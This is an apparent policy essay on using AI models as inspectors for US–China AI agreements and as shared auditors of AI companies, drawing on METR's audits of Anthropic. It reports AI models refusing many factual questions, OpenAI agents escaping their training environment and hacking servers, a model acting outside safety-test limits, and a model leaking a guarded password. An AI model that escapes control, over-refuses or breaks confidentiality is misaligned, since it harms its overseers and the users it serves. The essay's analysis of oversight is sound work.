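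MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until confidence-building has restored some trust, but Dong would build the means of checking first because trust is scarce. The two approaches conflict less over the next year than they seem to, because engineers can develop and test checking tools before anyone makes a commitment. Amodo is building a pilot system, on a rack of Nvidia H200s, that checks a computation by repeating parts of it. Its partner Lucid Computing is testing similar methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, who publish their results even when a method fails. If Amodo and Lucid published their designs, a Chinese team could try to defeat those designs at home without joining an American project.

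### An inspector that both might accept today

The table compares the four inspectors the two countries could most plausibly consider. Neither government has stated a view on any of them, so the objections are inferences from the positions described above.

| Inspector | Capability China would gain from its weights | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese public model | None | It may have a backdoor and would be about nine months behind the newest American models | American experts could search it for weaknesses |
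| American public model, such as Ergo | Little or none | It would be weaker than the best Chinese public model | It may have hidden functions |
| Restricted American model, such as Mythos 5 | Perhaps nine months | China could capture it, and its use would conflict with present limits on access | It may have hidden functions, and Washington might refuse a full examination |
| Model built jointly | Depends on what American engineers contribute | Chinese engineers would learn American methods | American engineers would learn how Chinese laboratories work |

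Only the first two options seem compatible with current policy in both countries. They could also be combined. If a Chinese and an American public model examined the same records separately, and a verdict counted only when they agreed, a backdoor in one model would not be enough to clear a violation. However, the weaker model would limit the audit, and every disagreement would produce an "unsure" result.

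Such a pair could check fairly simple claims. Amodo's examples include claims that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones, and that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Public models should be able to read the relevant records. They would be much less reliable at finding an ability that the newest American model had learned to hide, and China would have to accept that it might not learn of such an ability.

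The two governments might first use the inspector on a small scale, through the incident channel. According to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Evaluators have also found Kimi K3 acting outside the intended limits of a safety test. If one government reported a similar escape and said it had shut the model down, the other might want to confirm the shutdown before deciding whether to disconnect its own networks. A public model could check a fixed set of logs and answer a few agreed questions without an inventory of the country's chips. False logs could still produce wrong answers, so at first the result should only supplement what the other government could see from outside.

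### If the lag closed, reversed or differed by field

If China caught up, the inspector's abilities would no longer be a reason for disagreement, and both sides could use the strongest inspector available. China would also lose less from a halt. Leaks of secrets would still matter, perhaps more, since a single good method could put one country ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, near-equal rivals are the most tempted to race, so the two countries might find it easier to agree on an inspector just when they were less interested in an agreement.

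The common level might not rise as China's best models improve. Chinese companies benefit from publishing weights while they are trying to win users from American rivals, but a company with the world's best model might prefer to sell access to it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The best models in both countries could then pull further ahead of the best public model, leaving the two sides with a weaker candidate for the inspector than a narrow gap between the countries would suggest.

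If China took the lead, each government would probably adopt the other's arguments. American experts would ask to see how a Chinese inspector had been trained, and Beijing would worry about what they might learn. China used export controls as leverage in 2025, when it restricted rare earths in response to American tariffs, so it might well restrict its best models too. Constraints that fell mainly on the lagging party would then fall on the United States. An agreement that defined the inspector as the best model both sides can download would survive a change of leader better than one that named an American or a Chinese product.

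China's lag probably differs by field already, so a single capability level for the inspector is misleading. If China were two months behind in ordinary programming but 12 months behind in finding software weaknesses, an inspector that matched the American frontier in programming would transfer at most two months of progress, while one that matched it in hacking could transfer a year's worth. Checking a limit on training runs mainly requires reading code and records, but judging whether a model is a dangerous hacker may require much of the ability that the United States now restricts in Mythos 5.

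The two countries could therefore begin with rules that an inspector can check using skills they both already have. They could also train an inspector with as little knowledge of hacking and biology as possible. Safeguards like those on Fable 5 would not be enough, because anyone who obtained the weights could try to train them away. Leaving out the knowledge would be safer, but models probably learn something about software weaknesses just by learning to program, as good programmers do.

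## What competing companies accept from a common auditor

Unlike rival governments, AI companies already let outsiders examine their models. The terms these companies have accepted are the best evidence of what a developer near the frontier will disclose, and to whom.

Competing companies in the same country have one advantage over rival states, because they share courts. If an auditor passed one client's training method to another, the injured company could sue for damages and ask a judge to stop the rival from using the method. The United States and China have neither remedy against each other. But the company would have to show that the rival had not found the method independently, which the Navier–Stokes dispute suggests is hard, and damages would not restore its lead.

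Companies also have more rivals to worry about. Between two states, secrets can leak in only two directions, but an auditor with four clients could leak them in 12, since each client has three competitors. But the leading American companies are probably closer in capability to one another than to China, and they sell access to most of their best models. A rival would therefore gain less by capturing an auditor built from one of those models.

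The other difference is that an auditor's AI tools tend to come from a company it audits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, took no payment for a recent study of Anthropic. But it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Its researchers used Anthropic's public API, which customers' programs use to send questions to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have blocked the tests.

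An API returns a model's answers but not its weights or training data. The exercise covered only models already released. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before publishing the results, but GPT-5 was not tested. In the terms used for states, the two companies stayed at the common level, apart from the relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their results on August 27. OpenAI included some of its attack prompts and the models' reasoning. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, and resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI warned against strict comparisons, partly because it knew its own models better. In one set of tests, it had replayed attacks that people had developed against particular models.

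Some know-how passed between the companies. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests had found areas where its models could improve, and that some of the test scenarios were new to it. Bucknall and colleagues would class this as the riskier kind of cooperation. But publication gave every other developer much of the same information, so neither company gained much advantage over them.

### What Anthropic showed METR

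METR is the closest thing to a common auditor today. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. Except where the report notes otherwise, no company withheld information important to METR's conclusions.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows more clearly what a company keeps back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, which covers models that might act against their developer's intentions. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

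Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. Examples found only in the internal version of the report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

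The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

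A reader of the public version would have been more reassured than METR was. But these two cases do not prove that Anthropic withheld material to look better, since the material may have been commercially sensitive.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found the report's own evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". An inspector limited to "true" or "false" would have answered "true" to Anthropic's conclusion and not revealed the weak case for it, unless the verifying party had thought to ask about the evidence.

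METR's largest study lasted from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

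Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic says in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So a leading company was willing to show an auditor this evidence but thought that a written account of it could help competitors. Anthropic has an incentive to think so, but the redactions are still the most direct evidence available that a leading company fears capability transfer through an audit.

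METR's conclusion may help competitors too. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. A rival that had hesitated to hand more of its research to AI agents now has a reason to try, even without seeing how Anthropic uses them.

METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The same right would suit an AI inspector, which could disclose this in one or two bits of information without revealing the evidence. This would make it harder for the inspected party to remove the most damaging evidence unnoticed.

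On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic said it cannot publish some information about computing power and training, so it shows this information to evaluators, who report their reasoning and conclusions. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings but can no longer veto publication of their risk analysis.

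SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence to act as a real check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about revocation is the most relevant to states, because a government could also expel an inspector whenever it chose. In that respect, Anthropic's voluntary arrangement is more like a treaty than a compulsory audit.

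A common auditor is also attractive to thieves, since a single break-in could expose several companies. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

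### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can agree to an outside investigation and still disagree with its staff about what they may tell the investigators. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter on October 8, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

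OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

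Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared. But the dispute could affect audits whichever account is right. METR's study of Anthropic relied on about 15 interviews, and employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably tell an auditor less. A company could reduce this uncertainty by giving its staff written rules. An AI inspector that worked only from a fixed set of records would avoid the problem, but it would miss anything employees know but haven't written down.

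### Compulsory audits

Illinois has gone further than these voluntary arrangements. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, its SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so some of these developers may well share an auditor. They will then want to know what the auditor may keep after an audit, and whether someone who has seen one developer's secrets may work on a competitor's audit.

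In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, to test models before release, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Every leading developer would then show its models to the same auditor.

### One AI auditor with several clients

If the common auditor were an AI that examined four developers in turn and remembered earlier audits, it could reveal one client's secrets to another without mentioning the first. For example, it might learn at one company that a cheap training method works well but makes models hide their mistakes. It would then have good reason to ask the next company for any records of that method. Engineers there who had never considered the method would learn from the request that it was worth investigating.

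Simply telling the auditor to keep secrets would be poor protection. In one set of trials in OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for guarding a password. But in an example from a harder test, Opus 4 identified an attempt to trick it and then revealed the password anyway. Newer models may do better, but a client could try many times.

Wiping the auditor's memory between clients would stop this kind of leak. It would also remove one advantage of a common auditor, its ability to compare companies and recognise a fault it has seen before. The clients could let the auditor carry forward a short list of findings if each client approved the entries about itself, but a company would probably strike out the most useful entries.

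Wiping the auditor's memory does not remove what the supplier has built into it. If the auditor misses a hidden ability in the leading company's newest model, the supplier will improve the auditor's prompts or train it further, then send the improved version to the next client. That client may see prompts developed on the leader's system, and the auditor's weights may retain details from the leader's records. The supplier could develop its methods only on public models, but the auditor would then be less prepared for the newest ones. The supplier could also wait until the leader releases its model before using the new methods elsewhere, but other audits would be weaker in the meantime.

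The company supplying the AI auditor may also compete with the company being audited. If Claude audited OpenAI over Anthropic's API, OpenAI's training code would pass through Anthropic's computers, much as Rowstron's test files went to Google. If OpenAI ran Claude in its own data centre instead, it might copy Claude's weights. Enclaves would reduce both risks but not remove them.

A competitor that supplies the auditor could also withdraw it. Shortly after the 2025 exercise, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, citing terms that forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's retelling of a TechCrunch article. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said this was unrelated to the safety tests. Still, an audit that finds a fault helps the developer improve its product, so a supplier with such terms would need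 to make an exception for audits. If a company could not release a model without an audit, a rival supplying the auditor could delay the release by withdrawing it.

### How accountants handle rival clients

Large accounting firms routinely audit companies that compete with each other. They assign separate teams and restrict who may see each client's files. The international code of ethics for accountants lets them use experience from past work when serving a new client, but not a former client's confidential information. People find it hard to separate the two. It may be impossible for an AI trained on past audits, because its weights do not store experience and confidential information separately.

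American law also tries to keep auditors from growing too close to a client. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from keeping a public company's books or designing its financial systems while auditing it, so that the firm does not check its own work. The lead partner must hand the audit to another partner after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, the firm cannot continue as auditor. For an AI auditor, the equivalent of a new partner would be a model from a different supplier, because another copy of the same model would have the same blind spots.

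The rule against checking one's own work would prevent Claude from serving as Anthropic's independent auditor. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the company's risk assessment, which may be useful as an internal check. Accountants do not need a rule against auditing a competitor's products, because accounting firms do not compete with most of their clients, but AI developers would want one. Together, the two rules would exclude every company with a frontier model, because each is either the developer under audit or one of its competitors.

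A published model that the auditor ran on its own computers would be a reasonable compromise. A competitor might still have built the model, but that competitor would not see the files and could not switch the auditor off. As with audits between states, the model may not be strong enough to analyze the newest systems.

Financial auditors also have common accounting standards to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies rarely make structured, standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. If she is right, separation rules can protect secrets and limit bias, but auditors would still lack a standard for deciding what counts as passing.

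### What works without a court

Two rival states could adopt several of these practices. They could wipe the inspector's memory between audits, develop its methods only on public models, and let it report whether withheld evidence affected its findings. But they would have to rely on the supplier's records to know what had gone into the inspector's training.

Other practices depend on a legal system that both sides accept. METR's six employees at Anthropic work in a country where the company could sue them for revealing its secrets. Evaluators from a rival state could go home with what they had learned, and their government might reward them for it. After the Long March reviews, the United States could penalise Loral but could not take back whatever Chinese engineers had learned.

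Companies can give a few trusted people wide access and rely partly on contracts to keep them quiet. A leading state should assume that its rival will learn anything the rival's inspectors see, whatever agreements those inspectors have signed. States therefore have much more reason than companies to use an AI inspector whose memory they can wipe, even if experienced people would do the job better.
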